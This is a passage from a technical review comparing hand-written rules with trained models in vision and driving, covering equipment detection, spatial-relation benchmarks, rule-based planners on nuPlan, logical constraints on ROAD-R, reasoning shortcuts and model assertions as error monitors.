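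Xiong and Tang (2021), in *Pose guided anchoring for detecting proper use of personal protective equipment*, kept some hand-written rules but used them to choose where to check for equipment, not to decide whether it was there. They object that an overlap rule passes a worker who is only holding a hard hat, and that in a crowd one worker's hat falls inside another's box. Their system first estimates each worker's skeleton. Hand-written rules about the body then mark out a patch where a hat or vest should be, adjusting its position and size for the way the worker is facing. A small trained network classifies whether the item is in the patch.

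On Xiong and Tang's own dataset, this method reached an F1 score of 0.97 for hard hats and 0.95 for vests, and they report better accuracy than existing methods. Those figures can't be compared with Nath and colleagues' 72.3%, which is a different measure on different pictures. The real difficulty in matching boxes is their ambiguity rather than the number of pairs to check. Xiong and Tang warn that this number grows exponentially, but their own examples show that it is the number of items multiplied by the number of workers (two items and two workers make four pairs, two items and five workers make ten). Even a hundred items and fifty workers make only 5,000 pairs, which a computer can check in an instant.

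Other work has also found that a staged design can be competitive. *PPE-Glove Detection for Construction Safety Enhancement Based on Transfer Learning* reports a mean average precision of 78.48% for a network that detects gloves directly. A staged alternative, which finds hands and then classifies them, scored higher, but on a different metric, so the size of its advantage is unknown. Wójcik and colleagues describe a similar two-stage system from 2018 for safety harnesses, in which a detector finds the workers and a second network checks whether each is wearing a harness. In all these cases, the stage that works well is the one where a trained model processes the relevant pixels again. The hand-written rule is a short statement of where those pixels are, such as "gloves are on hands", and has few exceptions.

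### Rules as a substitute for labels

None of these comparisons accounts for the work of labelling the trained network's data. Sárkány, Csákvári and Olasz (2019) designed a system to reduce that work in *Combining Common Sense Rules and Machine Learning to Understand Object Manipulation*. It detects when somebody picks an object up from a table or puts one down, and it needs no training examples of either action.

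The program relies on two common-sense observations: a hand stops for an instant when it grasps or releases something, and the table looks different before and after. It uses an existing pose model to locate the elbow and wrist, and marks each moment when the forearm's speed reaches a local minimum. It discards the moment if a hand detector finds no hand at that spot. It then searches up to 120 frames (4.8 seconds) before and after the moment for a frame on each side in which the hand is away, and subtracts one frame from the other. After masking body parts and other movement, it reports an event if the changed area covers more than 1% of the image. If the person only rested a hand on the table, the two frames match and the program reports nothing.

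The saving comes from making the problem smaller at each stage. A colour frame at the resolution Sárkány and colleagues used has about 6.2 million numbers. The pose model reduces the person in it to 17 joints with two coordinates each, or 34 numbers. They think people can write workable rules only for data with two or three effective dimensions, so a programmer needs trained models to reduce the data to that level. They acknowledge that each reduction loses information, which is why their program goes back to the pixels for the final comparison.

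Their test used about 36 minutes of video from diagnostic interviews with three children, and compared eight versions of the pipeline with different components switched on. This can show which rules improve the results, but the test did not compare the pipeline with a network trained on the whole task.

The people who marked the true events for the answer key used the same written definition as the programmers. It counts only events shorter than ten seconds, and it requires the object to be visible for a few frames and the hand to move roughly a hand's width away. Sárkány and colleagues acknowledge that a human observer would count some of the excluded events as picking something up. If a child takes twelve seconds to lift a doll, the test excludes the event, so the system can't be wrong about it. A good score would therefore mean that the program matches the written definition, but the test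 doesn't measure how well that definition matches what people mean by "picking up."

### How far names and boxes go

*SpatialSense* (Yang, Russakovsky and Deng, 2019) removes the need for a detector. Each system receives the correct names and boxes of two objects, along with a phrase such as "on" or "behind", and must decide whether that relation holds in the picture, so any mistake is about the relation.

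Two of their systems did not receive the picture as input. One network received the names and the phrase, and the other received the boxes and the phrase. Both were trained, so neither is a hand-written rule, but their combined inputs are those a typical rule layer uses. They therefore help estimate how well any rule over boxes could perform.

There is a ceiling, and it can be written down. Let *x* stand for everything the rule receives, and let *η*(*x*) be the share of scenes with those same inputs in which the relation really holds. The best any rule can do is to give the more common answer for each *x*, so its accuracy is at most

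$$A_{\max} = E\big[\max(\eta(x),\ 1-\eta(x))\big]$$

Suppose 100 photographs produce the same names and boxes for a ball and a child, and the ball is in front of the child in 70 of them. Any rule that uses only those names and boxes must give the same answer for all 100, so it gets at least 30 wrong, however many clauses it has. The score of a network trained on the same kind of input shows that the best possible accuracy is at least about that high, though a better network might get closer to it.

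On ordinary datasets, rules that use only a detector's object names and boxes seem able to score well. In Visual Genome, a large collection of labelled photographs, 66% of the spatial relations are "on", as are 89% of those involving a table. Yang and colleagues trained a network to choose among nine spatial phrases from the object names alone, and it was right 76.0% of the time on Visual Genome. A network given only the boxes was right 65.3% of the time.

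Yang and colleagues then collected examples meant to defeat such guesses. Annotators looked at a photograph and proposed either a true relation that sounded unlikely or a false one that sounded plausible. A "robot", which averaged the predictions of a names-only and a boxes-only network, predicted whether the relation was true. If its prediction was correct, the annotator had to try again. The researchers retrained the robot now and then so that annotators couldn't keep exploiting one weakness. They collected 17,498 relations in 11,569 images, half true and half false for every phrase, so blind guessing scores 50%.

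To measure the robot's effect, they collected a second set without it and compared samples of equal size. With the robot, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 56.4% using names alone, and from 71.3% to 65.2% using boxes alone. The figures for the full adversarial set are below.

| Accuracy (%) | All phrases | on | in | above | next to | to the left of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 60.1 | 63.2 | 54.4 | 60.4 | 56.8 | 51.7 |
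| Boxes only | 68.8 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Names and boxes | 71.1 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 |
| Best network with the image (DRNet) | 71.3 | 79.4 | 69.8 | 62.8 | 59.9 | 63.5 |
| People | 94.6 | 95.7 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 94.5 | 88.8 |

People reached 94.6%, so the pictures nearly always contained the answer. The box-only network fails in predictable cases. A lamp can be close to a sofa in the flat image but metres behind it in the room. A person on a car's left may appear to its right in the photograph if the car faces the camera. Two students sitting close together aren't next to each other if a third sits between them, and a rule that uses only the first two students' boxes can't account for the third.

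The surprising result is in the fourth row. Yang and colleagues tested five relation-recognition networks that did see the image, and the best of them scored about the same as names and boxes combined. The test set has about 3,500 relations, which gives each score a margin of roughly 1.5 points either way, so the gap of 0.2 is too small to be meaningful. The errors of all five networks also correlated with those of the box-only network, at between 0.31 and 0.60. Yang and colleagues conclude that the image networks relied heavily on box positions. The lower correlations are only moderate, but together with the scores they make this explanation plausible. A trained model may not use the context it is given, especially when a shortcut already gets most answers right.

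The annotators chose examples that would be hard to judge from names and boxes alone, so a score near 70% is a poor guide to how often a box rule would fail on a normal day at a building site. The image networks learned from only about 11,000 relations, with methods that are now seven years old, so their failure is weak evidence about current networks. The ceiling for a rule that receives only two names and two boxes is the same now as in 2019, because it follows from the inputs.

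The dataset also gives a rare chance to apply the Good-Turing estimate to real counts. Annotators typed object names freely and produced 3,679 different ones, of which 2,139 appeared only once. Each relation names two objects, so there were 34,996 mentions in all, and the estimated chance that the next mention is a name not yet seen is

$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{2{,}139}{34{,}996} \approx 6\%$$

That rate of novelty is high after 35,000 observations. It is probably higher than for ordinary scenes, because surprising objects helped annotators beat the robot and because two people may type different names for the same thing. Even so, a rule layer with a fixed list of classes would continue to have no entry for a small share of the objects people chose to point at.

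### Programs written by a language model

If nobody can list the rules in advance, a program could write a rule when the question arrives. Gupta and Kembhavi (2023), in *Visual Programming*, built a system called VisProg that does this with the language model GPT-3. They gave GPT-3 example instructions paired with short programs, and it wrote a new program for each new instruction. The programs call ready-made modules, such as a detector, an image cropper and a model that answers simple questions about a picture. To check whether the person left of the ladder is wearing a helmet, such a program might find the ladder, crop the image to the area on its left, find the person there and run the question-answering model on the crop.

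VisProg scored 50.5% on a sample of questions from GQA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer, while its question-answering module alone scored 47.8%. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) followed with *ViperGPT*, in which a model trained on code writes ordinary Python. It scored 48.1% on GQA, while BLIP-2, a vision-language model that ViperGPT can call, scored 44.7%. Neither system was trained on the task as a whole. Both results seemed to favor explicit logic, because the same perception models did better when a program called them than when they answered alone.

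In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) examined where ViperGPT's advantage over BLIP-2 came from. ViperGPT's developers had chosen a different set of modules for each benchmark, and the advantage disappeared when Khandelwal and colleagues ran it with a more general set. ViperGPT also kept much of its performance when they removed every module except BLIP-2, and when they removed only BLIP-2. On some benchmarks, splitting a question into smaller questions in plain English worked significantly better than writing code.

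Choosing the modules supplies context by hand, which matters in an open world. Someone who knows that most of a benchmark's questions are about object positions can include the tools for positions and leave out the rest. For a deployed system, the kind of question isn't known in advance. Generating programs removes the need to foresee each rule, but somebody still has to foresee which predicates the rules will need, because a program can't test for a relation that none of its modules can detect.

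Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) later addressed that weakness in *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API*. They had language-model agents write new functions for recurring sub-problems before answering, so people no longer had to define every tool in advance. Their system outperformed both VisProg and ViperGPT on questions about three-dimensional layout. The new functions still rely on a few trained vision models, and the code passes on those models' errors. Much stronger language and vision models have since replaced the ones in all of these tests, so the accuracy figures are out of date. Khandelwal and colleagues' method, which gives the trained model inside the system the same question on its own, is still the right way to see what the logic adds.

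### A rule-based planner that beat learned ones

The best result for hand-written rules comes from driving. The nuPlan benchmark tests planners, the parts of driverless cars that decide where to go over the next few seconds. It supplies the perception by giving each planner a lane map, a route, the state of the traffic lights and tracked boxes around everything nearby, all taken from recorded drives. In the closed-loop version, a simulator carries out the planner's decisions and the scene develops from there. Other vehicles either replay their recorded movements ("non-reactive") or respond to the car ("reactive"). The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and a few other things.

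Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, presented a planner called PDM-Closed that has no learned parts. It is built on the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers published in 2000 for how a driver follows the car ahead:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

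Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *a* its maximum acceleration and *s* the gap to the vehicle in front. The desired gap *s*\* grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing in, and the exponent *δ* sets how sharply acceleration falls near the target speed. On an empty road the car speeds up to *v*₀. If the gap shrinks to half the desired gap, the last term equals 4 and the car brakes at three times *a* or harder.

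PDM-Closed finds the centre of its lane on the map and assumes that everyone else will keep their current speed and direction. It then makes 15 plans by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions in the lane, simulates each plan and picks the one with the best score. An emergency brake overrides the choice if even that plan leads to an imminent collision.

On Dauner and colleagues' set of 1,118 scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 93 in non-reactive traffic and 92 in reactive traffic. (An early version of PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned part to PDM-Closed, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge.) The car-following formula alone scored in the high 70s, and the best earlier learned planner in the comparison scored in the low 70s. The ranking reversed on a test of how closely a plan matches what the human driver did next. PDM-Closed scored only 42 there, far below learned planners that drove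 badly in simulation. Much research until then had relied on that kind of test, and so had favored planners that drove worse in simulation.

Rules did very well here, although box rules do very poorly on spatial relations. One reason is that perception was perfect, which removes nearly all of the loss from compounding predicate errors. Another is that the task suits a general rule, since "keep a safe gap to whatever is ahead" covers lorries, bicycles and kinds of vehicle nobody has named. A third is that most of the recorded driving is routine.

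The planner also had help from the scoring, because at every step it chooses among the 15 plans by criteria that closely follow the benchmark's own. The learned planners were trained to imitate recorded drivers, who weren't driving for a score. Part of the gap therefore exists because one system was given the specification and the others had to infer something like it from examples. The result is still fair, since using a formula directly is sensible when the specification can be written as one and the facts are reliable. Production cars, however, have to get their boxes from sensors, and their developers aren't given a formula for good driving.

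### Rare scenarios and newer planners

PDM-Closed can shift a little within its lane but cannot leave it. When a broken-down van blocks the lane, all 15 of its plans end behind the van. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called interPlan around such situations. They altered nuPlan scenes to include things like construction zones, accident sites, people stepping into the road, and lane changes in heavy traffic.

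Neither the rule-based planners nor the learned ones could get through these scenes safely. The best performer was a hybrid in which a large language model chooses the manoeuvre and a rule-based planner carries it out. A language model that planned the whole movement did worse. The equipment studies reached the same division of labour from a different starting point. In them, a trained model classifies the situation and hand-written logic handles the part that a formula describes well.

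A programmer could add a rule for passing a blocked lane, which would probably fix many of the construction scenes. But the rule would need a predicate for "blocked", and a van waiting at a red light looks very much like a broken-down van until the light changes. The learned planners failed for a related reason. Their recordings contained few such scenes, and imitating thousands of ordinary drives teaches a model little about when to break the usual pattern.

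A later learned planner slightly outscored the rule-based PDM-Closed on ordinary scenes, but only with a rule-based step added. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates plans by gradually removing noise, as image generators do with pictures. On the same set of scenarios, the model alone scored about 90 in non-reactive traffic, against 93 for PDM-Closed, and about 83 against 92 in reactive traffic. Adding a rule-based step to refine and select its plans raised its scores to about 94 and 93.

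They also used a harder set, whose makers had run PDM-Closed on many scenarios of each type and kept the ones where it did worst. Like SpatialSense, the set was built against one competitor. In non-reactive traffic, PDM-Closed fell to about 65 and the learned planner beat it with 76. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed still led by 75 to 69, even though the scenes had been picked for its failures. With the rule-based step added, the learned planner scored 79 in non-reactive traffic and 82 in reactive traffic. This combination scored highest on both sets and in both kinds of traffic.

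*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner by trial and error in simulation instead of by imitation. Over 500 million steps, the planner was rewarded mainly for how much of the route it completed and penalised for infractions. It scored 91.3 in non-reactive traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, within two points of PDM-Closed, without any hand-written driving logic when it runs. People still wrote the reward, so their rules define what counts as good driving during training instead of what the car should do. If the reward had no penalty for driving on the pavement, the planner would do so whenever it was quicker.

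Rules beat learned planners for about two years on routine scenes with perfect perception, though only narrowly by the end. The claim that adding some hand-written logic improves a learned planner has held up better.

### What a benchmark can rule out

All of these tests are small beside the long tail. Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of situations, and an experimenter tries *n* independent ones and sees no failure. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving gives the largest failure rate that the clean run leaves plausible:

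$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \ \Rightarrow\ p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A planner that drove all 1,118 of Dauner and colleagues' scenarios without a crash could still have a crash rate of about one in 370 scenarios. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 crash-free scenarios, drawn in the proportions in which a car would meet them. Testing on rare-case benchmarks such as interPlan finds failures much faster, but the benchmarks' makers choose the mix of scenarios, so a score can't be converted into a crash rate on the road.

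Another gap is that none of the comparisons varies the inputs and the logic separately. A full design would have four arms: a hand-written rule over boxes, a trained model over the same boxes, a trained model over the whole image, and a rule whose predicates are trained models looking at the image. SpatialSense includes the second and third, Nath and colleagues include arms similar to both, and VisProg and ViperGPT approximate the fourth. Without all four on the same pictures, it's hard to say how much of a rule layer's error comes from the rules and how much from discarding the image before applying them. A further arm, in which the rule shapes the model during training, belongs to a separate line of experiments.

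Each study also tests a system only once, so none of these benchmarks measures the work of maintaining it over time. A programmer can quickly repair a rule that fails and read the change to see what else it affects, while a trained model needs new examples and may change its answers elsewhere. But the rule layer gets longer with every repair, as SPAM's did in the 1980s.

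## Experiments that impose logical constraints on a trained detector

A developer can also apply rules to the detector itself, by penalising contradictory predictions during training, correcting them afterwards, or flagging them without changing the output. The rules in these experiments mostly state which predictions can be true together, for example that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. The model still has to determine which of the possible predictions is true.

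### The ROAD-R rules

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, published the first public driving dataset with rules of this kind. They wrote the rules for ROAD, an existing set of 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a car in Oxford. Annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and given each box every label that applied from a list of 41. Ten labels name the thing in the box ("cyclist"), 19 describe what it is doing ("overtake", "red traffic light") and 12 give its location ("incoming lane", "bus stop").

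Giunchiglia and colleagues first wrote a list of rules by hand and removed any rule that followed from the others. They then removed every rule that at least one existing label broke, which left 243. Of these, 214 state that two labels exclude each other. One requires every box to contain an agent, and another requires every agent except a traffic light to have a location. The other 27 link actions to agents, for example by allowing only pedestrians and cyclists to wait to cross. Giunchiglia and colleagues call the effort of writing the rules negligible compared with that of annotating the videos.

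With 41 yes-or-no labels there are 2⁴¹ possible answers for a box, or about 2.2 trillion. The rules allow 4,985,868 of them, roughly one in 441,000. On a logarithmic scale the reduction is less dramatic:

$$\log_2 4{,}985{,}868 \approx 22.2$$

The rules therefore provide as much information as about 19 yes-or-no answers, and the model has to get the equivalent of the other 22 from the picture. Nearly all of the five million permitted answers are wrong for any given box.

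The team filtered its rules against ROAD's labels, which kept a rule that is false on real roads and removed a true one. One of the 243 rules is "A cyclist cannot brake". ROAD's definition of braking mentions lit brake lights, which few bicycles have, so annotators apparently never gave a cyclist that label. The rule holds throughout the dataset, but it would be dangerous for a car to assume. The team dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some boxes carried both labels by mistake. It also left out rules about how people ought to behave, such as crossing only at crossings, because people break them.

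### Models trained without the rules

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video models on the labels alone. At a score threshold of 0.1, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the share reached 99%. At a threshold of 0.5, all six models sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green.

Much of the 90% figure may come from boxes that a model left partly or wholly unlabelled, because a prediction can break a rule by having too few labels as well as too many. Missing labels are real faults, but they differ from contradictions such as a light labelled both red and green. An empty prediction breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require an agent and a location, and most predictions broke roughly two. Raising the threshold removes labels, so it should reduce contradictions, yet the share of predictions that broke a rule rose.

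The more accurate models did not always break fewer rules. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) found the same in medicine in *Machine Learning with Requirements*. They trained several kinds of model to predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk can't fall as the period gets longer, but the neural networks predicted at least one fall for over 99% of patients. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did so for only about 20%, although they were the least accurate models at five years.

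### A penalty for contradictions

To use a rule in training, a developer has to turn it from a yes-or-no condition into a number that varies smoothly with the model's scores. Giunchiglia and colleagues added this term to the ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\text{rules}} = \alpha \sum_i \big(1 - t(r_i)\big)$$

Here *t*(*rᵢ*) measures how fully rule *rᵢ* is satisfied, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *α* sets the weight of the rules relative to the labels.

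Take the rule "not both incoming and outgoing", and suppose the model gives a car 0.7 for incoming and 0.6 for outgoing. Under the product version of the logic, the degree to which both labels hold is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. So *t* is 0.58 and the penalty is 0.42. Semantic Loss, a related method, treats 0.58 as the probability that the rule holds and takes its negative logarithm:

$$-\ln(1 - 0.7 \times 0.6) = -\ln 0.58 \approx 0.54$$

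Neither number depends on which way the car is going, but an ordinary label loss does. With cross-entropy, a common choice, the loss for the two scores is 1.27 if the car is incoming and 1.71 if it is outgoing. The rule penalty is 0.42 in both cases.

The penalty still pushes the scores in a particular direction. Under the product version, the push on each score is proportional to the other score, so the 0.6 is pushed down slightly harder than the 0.7. If the car is really outgoing, the true label's score gets the stronger push. The Gödel version uses the smaller score as the penalty (0.6 here) and pushes only that score down. The Łukasiewicz version uses the amount by which the two scores together exceed 1 (0.3 here) and pushes both down equally. In all three versions, a model that scores both labels at zero incurs no penalty under this rule. Where annotators have labelled the car, the label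 loss usually outweighs these effects. On unlabelled pictures, the penalty can only reinforce whichever label the model already scores higher.

The table gives mean average precision, in percent, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The penalty columns use the Łukasiewicz version.

| Model | No rules | Penalty in training | Correction with fewest changes | Correction weighted by reliability | Penalty and weighted correction |
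|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

The penalty raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points in four models, made no difference in a fifth and slightly lowered it in a sixth. Although it was meant to enforce the rules, it never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke one. This is probably because the penalty shrinks whenever the scores fall, but a violation disappears only when a score crosses the threshold. For example, if training lowers the scores of two labels that a rule forbids together from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.55, the penalty falls from 0.42 to 0.33, but the model still outputs both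 labels at a threshold of 0.5.

The accuracy gains are also less certain than they look. Each penalty figure is the best result from three values of *α*, and each figure with a correction step is the best from nine thresholds. The claim that rules can always improve a model rests on picking the best of nine variants for each model. Some of a one-point gain chosen this way could be luck. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds evidence that rules help. It tests a lower-memory version of the penalty on ROAD-R with different amounts of labelled data, and reports that the penalty improves strong models.

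Some rules give the model more information than "not both". Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, trained a network to steer a car in a racing simulator with no other traffic. Their rule was that a car close to one edge of the track must steer back towards the middle. The simulator supplied the car's position and angle, so the rule could specify the correct direction. Adding the rule lowered the steering error and a measure of dangerous steering, but weighting the rules too heavily made training worse. Few rules about labels can be checked against a measurement in this way.

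### Correcting the output

The correction step does not change the trained model. It replaces any prediction that breaks a rule with the nearest one that breaks none, so no violations remain. Finding that nearest prediction is a hard search problem in general (NP-complete), but with 41 labels a standard solver took at most about a millisecond.

Giunchiglia and colleagues first defined "nearest" as the fewest changed labels, and accuracy fell in all six models. One reason is that the method cannot choose between two labels that exclude each other. If a light scores 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green, deleting either label counts as one change.

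An empty prediction needs an agent and a location to satisfy the rules, unless the agent is a traffic light, which needs no location. None of the 243 rules requires a traffic light to have a colour either, so labelling the box a traffic light is the only way to satisfy every rule with one change. This follows from the published rules alone, and it may account for some of the lost accuracy.

The team then gave some changes more weight than others, so that the solver would avoid them. In the better version, the weight of changing a label is the model's average precision on that label multiplied by its confidence in this case. Suppose the model labels a light both red, with confidence 0.7, and green, with confidence 0.6, and its average precision is 0.5 for red and 0.3 for green. Removing red has a weight of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and removing green 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the solver removes green. This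 version never reduced accuracy, but it added at most 0.2 points in the table. In the combined system, most of the accuracy gain comes from the penalty, while the correction guarantees that the final labels satisfy the constraints.

The guarantee covers only consistency. If the light in the example was green, the corrected label, red, is consistent but wrong. A later rule could detect a problem from the uncorrected labels "red and green", but not from the corrected one. A careful design would pass on both the corrected labels and the fact that they needed correcting.

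### When the labels break the rules

*Machine Learning with Requirements* reports that ROAD's labels break some common-sense constraints, such as the rule that a vehicle can't be both incoming and outgoing. The team kept only rules that every label satisfied, so the 243 rules leave out the constraints that the labels break, though any real car would still need them. The paper calls it odd to train a model on data known to be wrong and then correct the model's output when it reproduces the errors.

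In *ROAD-Waymo*, Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024) corrected the labels instead. They adapted the ROAD-R rules into 251 rules for a larger collection of American driving videos and restored the rule about moving towards and away. A program checked every annotation and sent violations back to the annotators, and after four passes none remained. The process corrected 6,276 of about 54,000 tubes (one object's boxes linked through time), or roughly 12%.

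The effect on training was again small and mixed. On the test set, the Gödel penalty raised precision on locations from 15.7% to 16.9% but lowered it on actions from 16.0% to 15.7%, and training took about 2.75 times as long. The annotations comply with the rules, as Khan and colleagues guarantee, but an annotator could label an approaching car "moving away" in every frame and still pass all 251 checks.

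### Reasoning shortcuts

People had labelled all 41 properties in ROAD directly. Rules are appealing partly because they might make such labels unnecessary. A developer could record only when human drivers stopped, write a rule that drivers stop for pedestrians and red lights, and let the network learn both concepts from the pictures. Researchers call models *neuro-symbolic* when they combine learned concepts with written logic.

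Such models are prone to reasoning shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as any possible set but doesn't match the true concepts. Their example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. In a simplified version, the network estimates a probability *p* for "pedestrian" and *r* for "red light", and the logic combines them:

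$$P(\text{stop}) = 1 - (1-p)(1-r)$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out while the light is green. A correct model gives *p* = 1 and *r* = 0, so the car stops with probability 1. A model that has learned to treat pedestrians as red lights gives *p* = 0 and *r* = 1, and the result is the same. Both models also stop for real red lights and drive on when the road is clear. They fit every training example equally well, so more examples of the same kind don't help.

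The error becomes visible when someone reuses the concepts with a new rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The new rule is correct, but the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance doesn't stop.

They also prove a formula for counting such solutions. It assumes that the picture determines the true concepts and the concepts determine the right action. In the simplified example there are four kinds of scene. The scene with no pedestrian and no red light must map to "neither", because only that combination allows the car to go. Each of the other three scenes can map to any of the three combinations that make the car stop:

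$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

One of the 27 assignments is the intended one, and the other 26 are shortcuts. The rule and the stop-or-go labels therefore determine little by themselves, which is a form of underspecification. Training won't necessarily end in a shortcut 26 times out of 27, since a network may find some solutions much more easily than others.

Marconato and colleagues attribute the number of shortcuts to the written knowledge, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective and the design of the network. A standard test shows the effect of the data by giving a model pictures of two handwritten digits and only their sum. Suppose the training set contains only 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A model that reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3 gets both sums right. Adding the pair 2 + 2 = 4 rules this out, because the model would answer 6.

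Changing the logic engine isn't enough to prevent reasoning shortcuts, which can affect both models that apply the rules when they run and models that are only penalised during training, including those that use Semantic Loss. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) explain why shortcuts persist by formally linking them to the optima of the loss function, so better optimisation can lead a model directly to a shortcut.

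### Remedies for shortcuts

Applying the same counting method to the car shows how much each remedy helps:

| Added to the stop-or-go labels | Assignments that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Different scenes must produce different concepts | 6 |
| A second task with the ambulance's rule | 4 |
| Labels for pedestrians | 4 |
| Labels for pedestrians and red lights | 1 |

The second row is for training the network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts. This needs no labels, but one of the six remaining assignments swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" completely. Either adding the ambulance's task or labelling the pedestrians leaves four assignments. All four get pedestrians right and can only be wrong about the light when a pedestrian is present. However, the ambulance's task requires examples of correct ambulance driving, which may be harder to get than boxes around pedestrians.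 Only labelling both concepts leaves just the intended solution, but that requires the labelling that the rule was meant to avoid.

Marconato and colleagues also consider a fifth remedy, a network in which each learned concept can depend on only one true concept. This would remove every shortcut from the example, but the developer would first have to separate the parts of the image that show pedestrians from those that show lights, which is already much of the perception problem. An expert could also add more rules, though some might exclude the intended concepts as well as the shortcuts.

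Marconato and colleagues found in experiments on four datasets that shortcuts arise even when the data are plentiful and unbiased, and that no remedy works in every case. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) reports that shortcuts can also undo earlier learning. A model learned good concepts on its first task and lost them on the second, because a shortcut satisfied the rules on both the new examples and the old ones replayed alongside them. Developers who update a model in stages could have the same problem. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, calls the mismatch between how these models are trained and what people expect of them fundamental and underappreciated.

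This risk is smaller when a rule is written over an ordinary detector, because the detector learned its "pedestrian" class from thousands of examples that people labelled. The risk returns if a developer then fine-tunes the detector through the rule, using only the final stop-or-go decisions as labels, since nothing in that stage keeps the classes tied to their original meanings.

### Rules as runtime monitors

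A rule can meet a lower standard in a runtime monitor, where it only has to be broken more often when the model is wrong than when it is right. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* with *model assertions*, short functions that take a model's inputs and outputs and flag a probable error.

The experiments used six hand-written rules, each coded as a function. Three check vehicle detections in video and flag a car that vanishes for a moment and returns, appears only for an instant, or produces three heavily overlapping boxes. A fourth compares data from a car's camera with data from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Of the other two, one checks faces in television news and the other flags heart-rhythm classifications that switch back and forth within 30 seconds. The main body of each function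 is 7 to 23 lines of code.

For each assertion, Kang and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen flags by hand. Depending on the assertion, 88% to 100% of those flags marked real model errors. With a sample this small, even an assertion with 50 correct flags out of 50 could plausibly have a false-alarm share of up to about 6%. The precision is still high for such simple code. The assertions also caught errors that a confidence threshold would miss, including some with scores around the 94th percentile of all boxes.

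A monitor can have high precision and still miss many errors. The best evidence on how many are missed comes from a check of human labels. Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 video frames from a commercial service and found 32 wrong classes among 469 boxes. An assertion that an object must keep the same class from frame to frame caught 4 of the 32, or 12.5%. With so few errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 28%. A low rate makes sense because the assertion can't catch an error that is repeated in every frame, such as an annotator consistently labeling a van as a car.

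Flags can also improve the model. When Kang and colleagues used them to choose which frames people should label, a detector for one street camera reached a set accuracy with 40% fewer labels than when frames were chosen at random or by the model's confidence. They ran each of those trials only twice.

In another experiment, a program generated the missing labels. If a car is present in the first and third frames but absent from the second, the program can add a box to the second frame, midway between the boxes in the other two. Kang and colleagues retrained the street-camera detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of them flagged for flickering, with no new human labels. Mean average precision rose from 34.4% to 49.9%. On a driving dataset, where lidar detections supplied the missing camera boxes, it rose from 10.6% to 14.1%.

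These gains are much larger than those from the ROAD-R penalty, probably in part because the flicker rule uses neighbouring frames as evidence of which answer is right, and a "not both" rule has no such evidence. The street-camera detector had also been trained on general still photographs, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to one camera. The method relies on the detector being right most of the time. If it misses snow-covered cars in every frame, nothing flickers and the method corrects nothing.

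Checking whether sensors agree can miss errors in a similar way. The example function in Kang and colleagues' paper counts lidar boxes with no matching camera box, so it ignores a car that only the camera has found. A programmer can fix that by adding the reverse check, but no comparison of the two outputs can reveal a pedestrian whom both sensors miss.

When the sensors disagree, the monitor shows that at least one is wrong, but someone still has to decide what the car should do. Kang and colleagues suggest logging the event or shutting down an autopilot. They had not thoroughly tested assertions in systems that must react in real time, such as the validation layer aboard Waymo's cars.

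## Stress tests of models that pass their held-out tests

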